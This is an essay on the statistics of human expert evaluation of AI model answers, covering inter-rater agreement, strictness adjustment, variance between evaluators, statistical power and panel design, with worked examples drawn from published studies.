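*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. Graders again marked the work by hand against the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor's level in analysing a data centre.

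Unlike a win rate, these grades show that even the better model's work still needed correction.

The finding that models failed every task depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. In October it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The standard is also Epoch's own, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back. The averages cover few tasks, so a gap of 17 points between models is more convincing than a gap of two or three would be.

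Grading against a rubric does not guarantee better judgements either. The lawyers in JudgmentBench identified the better answer less often when they used a checklist than when they chose between two answers. If a checklist gives a point for each topic covered, an answer can get a high score by mentioning every topic, even if it gets the most important one wrong. For technical answers, the rubric should therefore also list errors serious enough to fail an answer outright.

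Automating the grading would save experts' time, but Hong found that the models' grading favored their own output over better human work. A small study could instead ask one expert to write the rubric before seeing any answers and a second expert to apply it. The second expert would have access to documentation and enough time to run any code. The intended readers could then compare the answers for clarity and usefulness.

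In the worked example, suppose such a check found a serious error in A's answer to question 3 and none in the other 15 answers. A's three wins on that question would still accurately record what the experts preferred. But a report of 11 wins and 2 losses should also state that one of A's eight answers was seriously wrong, that none of B's were, and that all three experts preferred A's wrong answer.

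## Whether disagreement between experts is error

In the worked example, A's overall lead of half a point doesn't match any one expert's ratings. Expert 3 put A ahead by 1.25 points, and the other two put it ahead by only 0.125 each. How much this matters depends on why the experts differ.

On one view, disagreement between experts is error. Careful experts would reach the same verdict, but people misread answers, get tired or understand the rating categories differently, so training, clearer definitions and averaging should all help. On the other view, experts disagree because they value different things. One engineer wants a source for every claim and another wants a short answer. Training them to agree would hide that difference, and averaging their ratings could produce a verdict that neither holds.

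The usual agreement statistics assume that disagreement is error. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan et al.) explains that these measures treat agreement as good and variation as bad, which implies a single correct answer. That assumption works for judging whether one statement follows from another, but much less well for judging how readable an answer is.

### Five experts who agreed on 55% of comparisons

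The experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* judged reports on real research questions in computer science. Four of the five had doctorates and one had a master's degree. For each question, they read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preferences, with ties allowed. Each question took them 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts judged each of the 600 resulting pairs, and they agreed on 55.0%.

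If wins, losses and ties were equally common, chance alone would produce 33% agreement, and if ties were very rare it would produce about 50%. Kappa could therefore be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.3. But the same experts agreed much more often when the systems differed more in quality:

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |
| A strong, a middling and a weak system | 64.1% |
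| All six | 55.0% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| The two best | 55.3% |

Equally careful experts can agree less often when the reports are closer in quality. If each expert independently picks the better report 90% of the time, two experts agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). If the reports are so close that each expert picks the better one only 60% of the time, they agree on 52%. Two other studies that the paper lists reported agreement of 68% and 84%, but each compared only three systems, so their experts were not necessarily more careful.

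In two further parts of the study, experts also rated single aspects of each report. Four "near experts" judged 60 pairs of reports on existing questions in or close to their field. All five then acted as "deep experts", judging 75 pairs on questions they had written about topics they knew very well. The table shows how often automated scores for each aspect matched the experts' overall preferences and their ratings of that aspect. These figures measure agreement between experts and a model, so they don't show how often experts agreed with each other.

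| Automated score | Near experts: preference | Near experts: aspect rating | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: aspect rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the question | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citations that support their claims | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Claims that have supporting citations | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

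The score for coverage matched the experts' ratings of coverage more than twice as often as it matched their overall preferences. An overall preference is therefore a poor guide to which report covers the question better.

The experts also seemed to weigh the aspects differently. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed relevance and whether claims had supporting citations. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to different ideas of what makes a good answer. This is plausible, but each expert's pattern is based on at most 30 pairs, and some differences would appear by chance even if all five weighed the aspects the same way.

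The effect of deeper expertise is also uncertain. Deep experts' preferences matched the model's overall score 57.3% of the time, compared with 65.0% for near experts. That gap is smaller than its standard error, and the two groups judged different questions.

In a follow-up, experts reviewed 151 cases in which they and the model had disagreed about relevance. Near and deep experts kept their own judgement at similar rates (15% to 17%), but near experts more often switched to the model's judgement, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective (p = 0.004). Someone who knows a topic less well may see a disagreement as their own mistake when a specialist would find both judgements defensible.

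Agreement also varies by subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Fleiss' kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Experts seem to agree more in subjects where they can check the content.

Experts sometimes agree on broad judgements, though. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which evaluates AI-written literature reviews, agreement between experts was 0.861 on overall utility. But high agreement doesn't prove good judgement. In the same study, two language models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every aspect, including those on which they matched the experts poorly. *LitReview Arena* suggests that both models favoured fluent writing and neat formatting.

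### High agreement with a low kappa

Percent agreement can be high even when experts never pick out the same answers. Suppose two experts each judge whether 100 answers are acceptable:

| | Expert 2: acceptable | Expert 2: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: acceptable | 90 | 5 |
| Expert 1: unacceptable | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90% of the answers. But each calls 95% of them acceptable, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and

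κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05.

If each had called half the answers acceptable and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80.

Both statistics are correct. The 90% estimates how often a second expert would give the same verdict, but kappa is more useful to a buyer who wants the experts to catch unacceptable answers, because each expert accepted every answer the other rejected. Kappa is unstable when one category dominates, however. It would have been 0.37 if the experts had agreed on two of the five answers each had rejected.

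In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), AI models acting as judges agreed 73.77% of the time on one measure of safety, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04.

The clinical study by Feng and colleagues has a similar gap. Physicians were within one step of each other on 74% to 77% of comparisons, but weighted kappa ranged from 0.09 (for verifiability) to 0.38. Two verdicts are often within one step by chance. Suppose 40% of verdicts are "about equal", 20% are "somewhat better" for each side and 10% are "much better" for each side. Two physicians who chose at random in these proportions would be within one step of each other 66% of the time. Someone who always chose "about equal" without reading the answers would be within one step of 80% of the verdicts.

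The weighted kappa in this study squares the differences between verdicts, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step one. A value of 0.09 means these squared differences were only 9% smaller than chance would produce. One reason may be that the three general-purpose models had similar win rates for verifiability, which left little to agree on.

Even so, the panel as a whole clearly favoured OpenEvidence on verifiability, with a win difference of 26.2 points (95% confidence interval 19.5 to 32.8). With many judgements, a study can establish which system experts prefer on average even when one physician's verdict on a pair hardly predicts another's.

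### Strictness and disagreement in ratings of business ideas

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. Experts scored six aspects on scales of four or five levels, with a written description of each level. They had at least five years' experience in the field. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for two of the three fields, where 12 and 4 experts took part:

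| Aspect | Language technology | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| User need | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Most values are close to zero, so written definitions did not ensure agreement. But the study's design probably lowered some values, because experts scored the later aspects only for ideas that had passed the earlier ones. This removed the weakest ideas and left less difference in quality to agree on.

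Evaluators also differed widely in their average scores, especially for user need and market size. Some of this variation may be because they rated different ideas. Differences were also large in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, where evaluators' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%.

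Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts had different but consistent standards. They found more agreement when they compared which ideas each expert rated above their own median, dividing the number of ideas both experts rated that way by the number at least one did. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because two people who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33 on this measure and about 0 on alpha.

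Their test with AI judges is more convincing. They gave language models examples of past scores, either from the expert whose scores the model had to predict or from other experts. When the models saw the expert's own scores, the ideas they rated above the median matched that expert's more closely on five of the six aspects. For technical validity, the overlap rose from 0.594 to 0.714. A difference in strictness cannot easily explain this, because strictness does not affect which ideas are above an expert's own median. But for innovativeness, the other experts' scores worked better (0.759 against 0.715).

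### Adjusting for strictness

To remove differences in strictness, a researcher can *centre* the ratings by subtracting each evaluator's mean. A 4 from someone who averages 3 becomes +1, and a 4 from someone who averages 4 becomes 0. To *standardise* the ratings, the researcher also divides each result by the evaluator's standard deviation, so that evaluators who use more of the scale don't have more influence.

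Centring matters most when evaluators rate different answers. Suppose systems X and Y are equally good, but a strict expert gives every answer a 3 and a lenient one gives every answer a 4. If the strict expert rates 15 of X's answers and 5 of Y's, and the lenient expert does the reverse, X averages 3.25 and Y averages 3.75. Centring each expert's ratings removes this 0.5-point difference.

Centring can also remove a real difference between systems. If one expert rates only X and another rates only Y, both systems average zero after centring, however much better one of them is. Each expert should therefore rate answers from every system. When all the experts rate all the answers, as in the worked example, centring doesn't change any expert's comparison of A and B, and A's lead remains 0.5.

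After standardising, Expert 3 still accounts for 75% of the total lead for A, down from 83%. The three experts' standard deviations are 0.54, 0.44 and 0.81, so their leads for A become 0.23, 0.28 and 1.55 standard deviations.

Even that reduction may be a mistake. Within each system's answers, Expert 3's ratings are about as spread out as the others' (the standard deviations are about 0.56, 0.45 and 0.50). Expert 3's overall spread is larger only because they see a bigger gap between A and B. Standardising treats that opinion as a habit of using a wide range of the scale. Neither adjustment changes the order in which an expert ranks the answers, so neither can resolve a disagreement about what makes an answer good.

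### Discussion and re-rating in TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to collect reliable labels for a task with no answer key, judging proposals for AI safety research. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They also stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

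At first, the researchers agreed on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. After discussion, a researcher's strongly confident preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair 68% of the time. Comparing across discussion pairs was sensible because people who have just talked may agree out of politeness.

Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which fell slightly, from 53% to 49%, without the confidence filter. Among strong-confidence preferences, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but this could be chance because there were only about 60 or 70 comparisons on each side. Baig and colleagues also averaged the two discussion partners' initial scores, which gave 57%. This suggests discussion adds something averaging doesn't, though the samples are again small.

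For the final benchmark, they kept only strong-confidence preferences where the scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. Often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so they drew one score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. Excluding ties left 85 pairs for this estimate. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

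The 77% therefore applies to pairs selected for a clear preference, and is little evidence of how often researchers agree on typical proposals. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which may be too little to form a considered opinion.

The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. A language model assigned one main reason to each of 129 disagreements:

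| Main reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work or how future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

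Misreading, confusing text and missing knowledge cause about a third of the disagreements, and clearer writing or more time could fix many of these. About a fifth reflect different values. The largest group involves uncertain questions, such as whether a technique will work, and is hard to classify as either error or a difference in values. One of two researchers who disagree may be wrong, but nobody can tell which until someone tries the technique. Averaging is a reasonable way to handle that uncertainty, but training the experts to give the same answer would hide it.

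### Evidence that separates error from difference of opinion

The most direct test is to ask the same expert to judge the same pair again after a few weeks. If disagreement is only noise, two experts should agree with each other about as often as one expert agrees with their own earlier verdict. If experts repeat their own verdicts 80% of the time but agree with each other on only 55% of pairs, most of their disagreement must come from stable differences between them. If they repeat their own verdicts only 55% of the time too, noise is enough to explain the disagreement.

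The engineers in EngTrace matched their own earlier labels only slightly better than they matched each other's, which suggests that they had few stable differences. For *SciArena*, a platform on which researchers compare AI answers about scientific literature, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts repeat their judgements after at least two weeks and had a second expert judge the same 400 examples. They report that experts' preferences were stable over time. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* would have a stronger case for its conclusion if it had included repeat judgements by the same experts.

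Written reasons can show whether a disagreement reflects error or real variation. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the two contradict each other, and explained each label. In a second round, they judged the explanations, including their own. The study counts a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation, and as real variation otherwise. This rule finds slips but misses firmly held misconceptions, because someone who still believes a false claim will defend it again.

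The reasons experts give may also be incomplete or invented afterwards. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, adapted a language model to imitate each of nine experts who had scored business ideas. Adding an expert's stated criteria made the model's predictions less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts had described their criteria after scoring, so Lin and colleagues suggest that some descriptions may be rationalisations. But the model was small and matched the experts' exact scores less than 40% of the time, so it may have made poor use of the criteria. Experts in a small study should write their reasons as they judge.

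Discussion is most useful if the researcher keeps the scores from before and after it. An expert who changes a score after a colleague points out a paragraph they missed has corrected an error. Two experts who understand each other's reasons and keep their scores probably have a real difference of opinion. A senior colleague can also talk someone out of a correct judgement, so the revised scores aren't automatically better.

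Aspect ratings help show why experts disagree. If two experts agree that A is more accurate and B is clearer but prefer different answers, they are weighing accuracy and clarity differently. If they disagree about which answer is more accurate, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, and the researcher can check the facts.

### Each expert, majority vote or average

The worked example looks quite different under the three ways of summarising a panel:

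| Summary | Result for A against B |
|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2 wins, 1 loss, 5 ties |
| Expert 2 | 2 wins, 1 loss, 5 ties |
| Expert 3 | 7 wins, 0 losses, 1 tie |
| Majority verdict on each question | 3 wins, 0 losses, 3 ties, and 2 questions without a majority |
| Average rating | A leads by 0.5 |

A majority vote best suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a piece of code works, provided that most experts can find that answer and don't all make the same mistake. It is less suitable when experts differ in their values. If two experts always prefer the better-sourced answer and the third always prefers the shorter one, a system whose answers are better sourced but longer wins every question, although the third expert never preferred it.

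The majority vote also doesn't show how often the experts disagreed. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, all three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, so about 42% of the majority labels had a dissenter. The paper calls the 71.4% agreement between individual experts a practical upper bound for a model trained on their preferences. That bound seems too low, because with two possible verdicts the majority label matches a randomly chosen expert about 86% of the time (0.578 + 0.422 × 2/3). A model that predicted the majority label well could therefore agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other.

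Averaging can recover a shared opinion even from ratings that barely agree. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated answers from 1 to 5, and the average rank correlation between two of them was only 0.158. If the average correlation is r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the means of two similar panels of k experts as

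kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.158, the expected correlation between two panels' averages is about 0.36 for panels of three and 0.75 for panels of 16. The calculation is approximate for rank correlations, but it shows that averages from 16 experts are much more repeatable than averages from three. A repeatable average can still be a poor summary of what the experts want. If two panels are split in the same way between people who want sources and people who want brevity, their averages will be similar but suit neither group.

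A small study should therefore report each expert's results first, which takes only a few lines. An average is still useful when one system has to serve everyone, as when a company chooses one tool for all its engineers. If readers can choose for themselves, the separate results are more useful, especially with a note on what each expert looked for. An engineer who cares most about sources could then give more weight to the expert who does too.

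## What a small group of evaluators can show

A company can learn what its own three engineers think by looking at each engineer's results separately. Those results don't show what other engineers would think, which most readers of a published comparison want to know.

Statisticians call evaluators *fixed* when they are the only people of interest, and *random* when they are a sample from a larger population, such as everyone who might use the system. The ratings are the same either way, but the uncertainty is greater with random evaluators, because three other experts might have preferred B. A paper that reports that "experts prefer A" makes a claim about experts in general, so its evaluators are random even if it doesn't use the term.

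### Why more questions cannot replace more evaluators

In a *fully crossed* design, every evaluator judges both systems' answers to every question, as in the worked example. Each judgement gives a difference, A's rating minus B's, which has four parts:

difference = overall lead + question effect + evaluator effect + residual.

The question effect is large when A does unusually well on a particular question. The evaluator effect is large when a particular expert favours A more than other experts do. The evaluator effect doesn't include an expert's general generosity, which cancels out. The residual is everything else, such as one expert's reaction to one answer, or a rating mistake.

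With Q questions and E evaluators, the variance of the mean difference is

σ²(question) / Q + σ²(evaluator) / E + σ²(residual) / (Q × E),

where each σ² is the variance of that effect. The square root of the total is the standard error. More questions shrink the question and residual terms, but the evaluator term doesn't contain Q. An expert who strongly favours A on the first question will tend to do so on the hundredth as well, so asking that expert more questions only measures the same preference more precisely.

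In the worked example, a standard analysis of variance estimates the three variances at 0.16 for questions, 0.39 for evaluators and 0.28 for the residual. With eight questions and three experts, the terms are

0.020 + 0.129 + 0.012 = 0.161,

so the standard error is about 0.40 points. The paired t-test, which treated all 24 judgements as independent, put it at 0.17. The evaluator term is 80% of the total, and the table shows how little extra questions would help:

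| Design | Judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 experts, 8 questions | 24 | 0.40 |
| 3 experts, 80 questions | 240 | 0.36 |
| 12 experts, 8 questions | 96 | 0.24 |

With three experts, the standard error would stay above 0.359 no matter how many questions were used. These figures are only illustrative, because three experts give a very poor estimate of how much experts in general differ. Three of the seven fields that Xu and colleagues studied had only one expert, so the differences between experts in those fields cannot be estimated.

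### Four analyses of the worked example

Because Expert 3 supplies 10 of the 12 points in A's total lead, the strength of the evidence depends on what the researcher counts as one observation:

| Observations | Result | p | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 untied judgements | 11 favour A, 2 favour B | 0.022 | None, unless the judgements are independent |
| 8 questions, sign test | 5 favour A, none favour B, 3 are even | 0.0625 | These three experts would also favour A on similar questions |
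| 8 questions, t-test | A leads by 0.5 (95% interval 0.1 to 0.9) | 0.026 | The same |
| 3 experts, t-test | A leads by 0.5 (95% interval −1.1 to 2.1) | 0.31 | Similar experts would also favour A on these eight questions |

The sign test on single judgements treats Expert 3's seven preferences for A as seven separate pieces of evidence. If Expert 3 simply likes A's style, they are closer to one piece. Without Expert 3, A has 4 wins and 2 losses (p ≈ 0.69). Leaving out either one of the other experts instead gives A 9 wins and 1 loss (p ≈ 0.02). The evidence for A therefore comes mostly from Expert 3, but this doesn't justify excluding Expert 3, who may have noticed something the others missed.

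The analyses by question first average the three experts' differences, so each question counts once. They suit a company that only wants to know what these three engineers would prefer in future. The two tests' p-values fall on either side of the usual significance threshold because the t-test also uses the size of A's lead on each question. Expert 3 still has a large effect on the results, because only Expert 3 preferred A on questions 1 and 2.

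The analysis by expert has only three observations, the experts' mean leads of 0.125, 0.125 and 1.25 points. Their standard deviation is 0.65, so the standard error is 0.65 / √3 = 0.375 and

t = 0.5 / 0.375 = 1.33.

With only three observations, t has to exceed 4.30 to be significant. The interval includes a one-point lead for B, although no expert in the study rated B higher on average.

A claim about other experts and other questions has to account for the sampling of both experts and questions. The variance formula gives a standard error of 0.40 for such a claim, so A's lead is only 1.25 standard errors. The ratings therefore support a claim about these three experts but provide very little evidence about experts in general.

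### When unanimous experts are enough

All three experts put A ahead on average, but their agreement is weak evidence that A is better. If each expert were equally likely to favour either system, all three would favour the same one 25% of the time. Unanimity gives a p-value below 0.05 only with six or more experts (p ≈ 0.031 for six), by the same arithmetic as for a median's 95% interval.

A t-test can reach significance with fewer people because it also uses the size of each lead. If the three experts had put A ahead by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 points, t would be 8.7 (p ≈ 0.013). The test assumes that experts' leads follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with three values. Three experts must also agree closely, because their average lead has to be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of their leads to be significant. The required ratio falls to about 1.05 for six experts and about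 0.7 for ten.

If experts in general differ as much as these three, a study would need about 16 of them to rate the eight questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point lead. That estimate is rough, but it shows that three experts are far too few to detect a lead of that size reliably.

### False positives when a few people judge everything

Researchers often ignore variation between evaluators. In a survey of 95 human evaluations of text summaries published from 2017 to 2019, Steen and Markert found that 58 didn't report the total number of evaluators. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a study with 100 summaries and three ratings of each used three people, 300, or something in between. Only 26 of the 95 fully described which evaluators judged which summaries, and in almost all of those, the same few people judged every summary.

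Steen and Markert used simulations to find out how much this matters. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings from their 60 crowd workers, and the model included how much the workers differed in which systems they preferred. They then set the true difference between the systems to zero and generated 2,000 artificial studies for each design. Each study had 100 documents and three ratings per summary, and the total number of evaluators ranged from three to 300.

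With only three evaluators, standard tests produced false positives in about 40% of the studies, eight times the nominal 5%. Switching from the t-test to a non-parametric test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data, did not help. With 60 evaluators, the false-positive rate was still about 3 percentage points too high. It fell to 5% only when each person judged a single document and the researcher averaged the ratings of each document.

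The 40% figure comes from crowd workers judging the coherence and repetitiveness of news summaries. Experts on a technical subject may differ less in which system they prefer, which would lower the rate, but the experts in the worked example differ a lot.

Steen and Markert suggest two remedies. A researcher can use a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that accounts for variation between evaluators and between documents, or can average the ratings into groups that share no evaluators and test those averages. Neither helps much when the same three experts judge everything, because averaging would leave three observations and a mixed-effects model would have to estimate the variation between experts from only three of them.

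### Power with three evaluators and 100 items

If the analysis allows for variation between evaluators, the main risk is that a small study will miss a real difference between systems. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons of Likert ratings in papers from EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language processing. Each compared a new system with the best existing one. Of these experiments, 57% collected three ratings per item, and 69% used 100 items or fewer.

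Estimating the power of a rating study requires knowing how much evaluators and items typically vary, which published papers rarely report. One power analysis therefore fitted mixed-effects models to several large sets of ratings and chose two sets of variance estimates, one high and one low. The high estimates were typical of most of the data. The analysis then simulated studies of different sizes, with every evaluator rating every item.

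When variance was high, three workers and 100 items were enough to reliably detect (with the usual standard of 80% power) only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point item. When variance was low, the same design was still too small to reliably detect a difference of 0.05, or a fifth of a point on a five-point item.

The variance formula shows why. In the high-variance set, the standard deviation is 0.11 between workers' leads, 0.14 between items and 0.26 for the residual of a single rating. The residual variance counts twice, because each difference involves two ratings. With three workers and 100 items,

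0.14² / 100 + 0.11² / 3 + 2 × 0.26² / 300 = 0.0002 + 0.0040 + 0.0005 = 0.0047,

so the standard error is about 0.068. A study has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.19 here. Using 1,000 items would only lower this to 0.18. Using ten workers and the original 100 items would lower it to 0.11.

Even these figures are optimistic for three workers. Card and colleagues counted a result as significant when t exceeded 1.96. That threshold is right for a large sample of workers, but for three observations it should be 4.30.

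The same estimates roughly agree with Steen and Markert's 40% false-positive rate. If three workers each rated 100 items and a researcher treated the 300 differences as independent, the rate would be about 31% with the low-variance estimates and 50% with the high-variance ones. Because the data came from different tasks, the similarity suggests that the problem is not limited to summaries.

### Significant results that exaggerate

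A significant result from a small study is also likely to overstate the difference. Card and colleagues illustrate this with two chatbots, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study of 100 people would detect the preference more than 80% of the time, and a study of 25 people about 30% of the time. In the smaller study, a result is significant only if at least 18 people prefer the same chatbot. Any significant result that favors the right chatbot will therefore show at least 72% of people preferring it, instead of the true 65%.

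With three workers, 100 items and the high-variance estimates, an observed difference has to be at least 0.13 to be significant, even at the lenient threshold. If the true difference is 0.10, the study will detect it about 31% of the time, and when it does, it will overstate the difference by a third or more.

When the true difference is tiny, a significant result can favour the wrong system. If one system is better by 0.02 in the same design, about one in five significant results will favour the worse one. This is a good reason to distrust a large, surprising lead from a very small panel, especially if the researchers tried several measures and reported the one that gave a significant result.

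An ordered model may need fewer ratings than a linear one, as it did in Howcroft and Rieser's simulations, but a better model of the rating scale does not remove the variance due to differences between evaluators.

### Keeping track of who gave each rating

A group at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research has studied how many ratings researchers need to tell two AI models apart. Their earlier work treated ratings of different items as unrelated, even though one person usually rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption.

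Their clearest test used DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. The researchers simulated studies by drawing conversations and raters from it at random. One version kept the same raters for all the conversations, as in a real study. The other drew new raters for each conversation, which removes any link between a person's ratings. The researchers then compared a model that reproduced human labels with one that had 30% of its labels changed at random.

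With 5,000 ratings in total (40 raters and 125 conversations), the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis did not account for who gave each rating and 0.045 when it did. With 20% of the labels changed, 25,000 ratings were enough for significance if the analysis did not account for the raters, but even 50,000 were not enough if it did.

The group also used a set of online comments that the same people had rated in batches of 20. Keeping track of the batches raised the number of ratings needed to detect the difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Another measure, based on the average error in the distribution of labels, needed only twice as many.

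People disagree about safety and toxicity partly because their values differ, so the numbers may not apply to technical answers. Ignoring which evaluator gave each rating should still understate the uncertainty, because it does so whenever some evaluators consistently differ from others. Researchers can correct for this only if they record who gave each rating. Datasets often omit that information, though it is easy to keep.

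### More questions or more ratings per question

With a fixed budget, researchers can cover more questions or collect more ratings per question. The evidence on which is better seems contradictory at first.

Steen and Markert favour using more questions over collecting more ratings of each answer. They compared crossed designs, in which several people rate the same summaries, with nested designs, in which each person rates summaries of different documents. For the same number of ratings, nested designs always had more power, and their system scores were at least as close to the full results. Almost every paper in their survey therefore wasted part of its budget by collecting several ratings of each summary.

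The Rochester and Google group mostly favours collecting more ratings per item. In Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items and a measure based on average error, a significant result required at least 25 raters per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the work to unordered labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". According to the group's 2026 paper, adding ratings per item again improved reliability more than adding items, and about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if each item had more than ten.

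The results differ because the studies measure different things. The group's tests measure how closely a model's output matches what people think of each item, which requires an accurate picture of opinion on every item. Steen and Markert compare the systems' average scores, where errors on single items largely cancel. Homan and colleagues also found that more items and fewer ratings of each worked better when they counted the items on which one model came closer to human opinion than the other. A win rate for technical answers is more like this count.

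Card and colleagues recommend more workers per item. In their simulations every worker rated every item, so adding workers per item also increased the total number of workers. The total, rather than the number per item, determines how much the evaluator term shrinks.

The worked example shows the size of each effect. If its three experts had each judged eight different questions instead of the same eight, the standard error would fall only from 0.40 to 0.38. If 12 experts had each judged two questions of their own, it would fall to 0.22. Both designs need 24 questions instead of eight, but the number of judgements stays at 24. Twelve experts cost more to recruit and brief than three, but the total reading time is the same.

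A fully nested design gives no information about agreement between experts, because no two of them judge the same answers. A sensible compromise is to give every expert the same two or three questions and divide the rest among them.

### How many ratings make one item's score reliable

Some studies do need a reliable score for each answer, for example to choose the best answers or to test an automated judge against human ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula, which gave the repeatability of a panel's average, also gives the number of ratings each answer needs. For a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good", that number is k = 3(1 − r) / r, rounded up, where r is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same answers.

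| Correlation between two evaluators | Reliability of three evaluators' average | Evaluators needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 |

So three ratings per answer are enough only if the evaluators agree fairly well. A researcher rarely knows r beforehand but can estimate it in a pilot study.

For *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) used a pilot of 30 drawings to decide how many crowd workers should rate the creativity of each drawing by an AI model. The pilot gave r = 0.33, which would call for seven raters. Because 30 drawings give an uncertain estimate, they used its lower confidence limit of 0.21, which calls for 12. Krippendorff's alpha in the main study was only 0.25, but the averages of 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.80. With seven raters, a correlation of 0.25 would have given a reliability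 of 0.70, below the target.

A study can score single answers unreliably and still compare two systems reliably, or the reverse. In Steen and Markert's study, workers agreed poorly on the coherence of single summaries, but the system scores were very stable because the errors cancelled out over 100 documents and 60 workers.

A high kappa or alpha is no evidence that a panel is large enough to compare two systems. If three experts agree perfectly about the answers to four questions, the score of every answer is perfectly reliable for that panel, but four other questions might favour the other system. If the three experts all trained in the same laboratory and share its preferences, they would agree closely with one another, but experts from elsewhere might still disagree with all of them.

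### What three or four experts can do

A small panel is most useful for claims that don't depend on how typical its members are. For example, if one expert finds that an answer recommends a command that deletes the user's data, and a second person confirms it, the error is real regardless of which answer other experts prefer.

Several experts also catch more errors than one. In the study of Stack Overflow questions, programmers failed to recognise about 39% of wrong answers. If three evaluators each missed 39% of errors independently, all three would miss only about 6%. The real figure would be higher, because evaluators tend to miss the same persuasive mistakes. Experts are less likely to miss the same errors if they check different things, for example if one runs the code and another reads the sources.

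Finding no errors proves less. If a careful panel finds no serious error in eight answers, the system could still make serious errors on up to 31% of similar questions (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The panel would have to review 59 answers without finding a serious error to bring that limit below 5%. For this purpose, the number of questions matters more than the number of experts, provided the experts would notice an error.

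Three experts can also reveal a large, consistent difference. If each of them prefers A's answers to nearly every question, by about two points, a buyer has no good reason to wait for a larger sample. Unanimity among three people has a p-value of 0.25, but a buyer can also consider how large the leads are and whether the experts' reasons are convincing. This reasoning does not apply to a lead of a few tenths of a point, which is often the gap between competing systems.

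The experts' reasons may be the most valuable thing they provide. If an expert writes that B's answer describes an outdated version of a standard, anyone can check that claim. If the developers of B then find the same problem in other answers, the study has improved the system without estimating an average preference. Counting reasons is riskier, because if two of three experts mention poor sourcing, that does not mean that two-thirds of all experts care about it.

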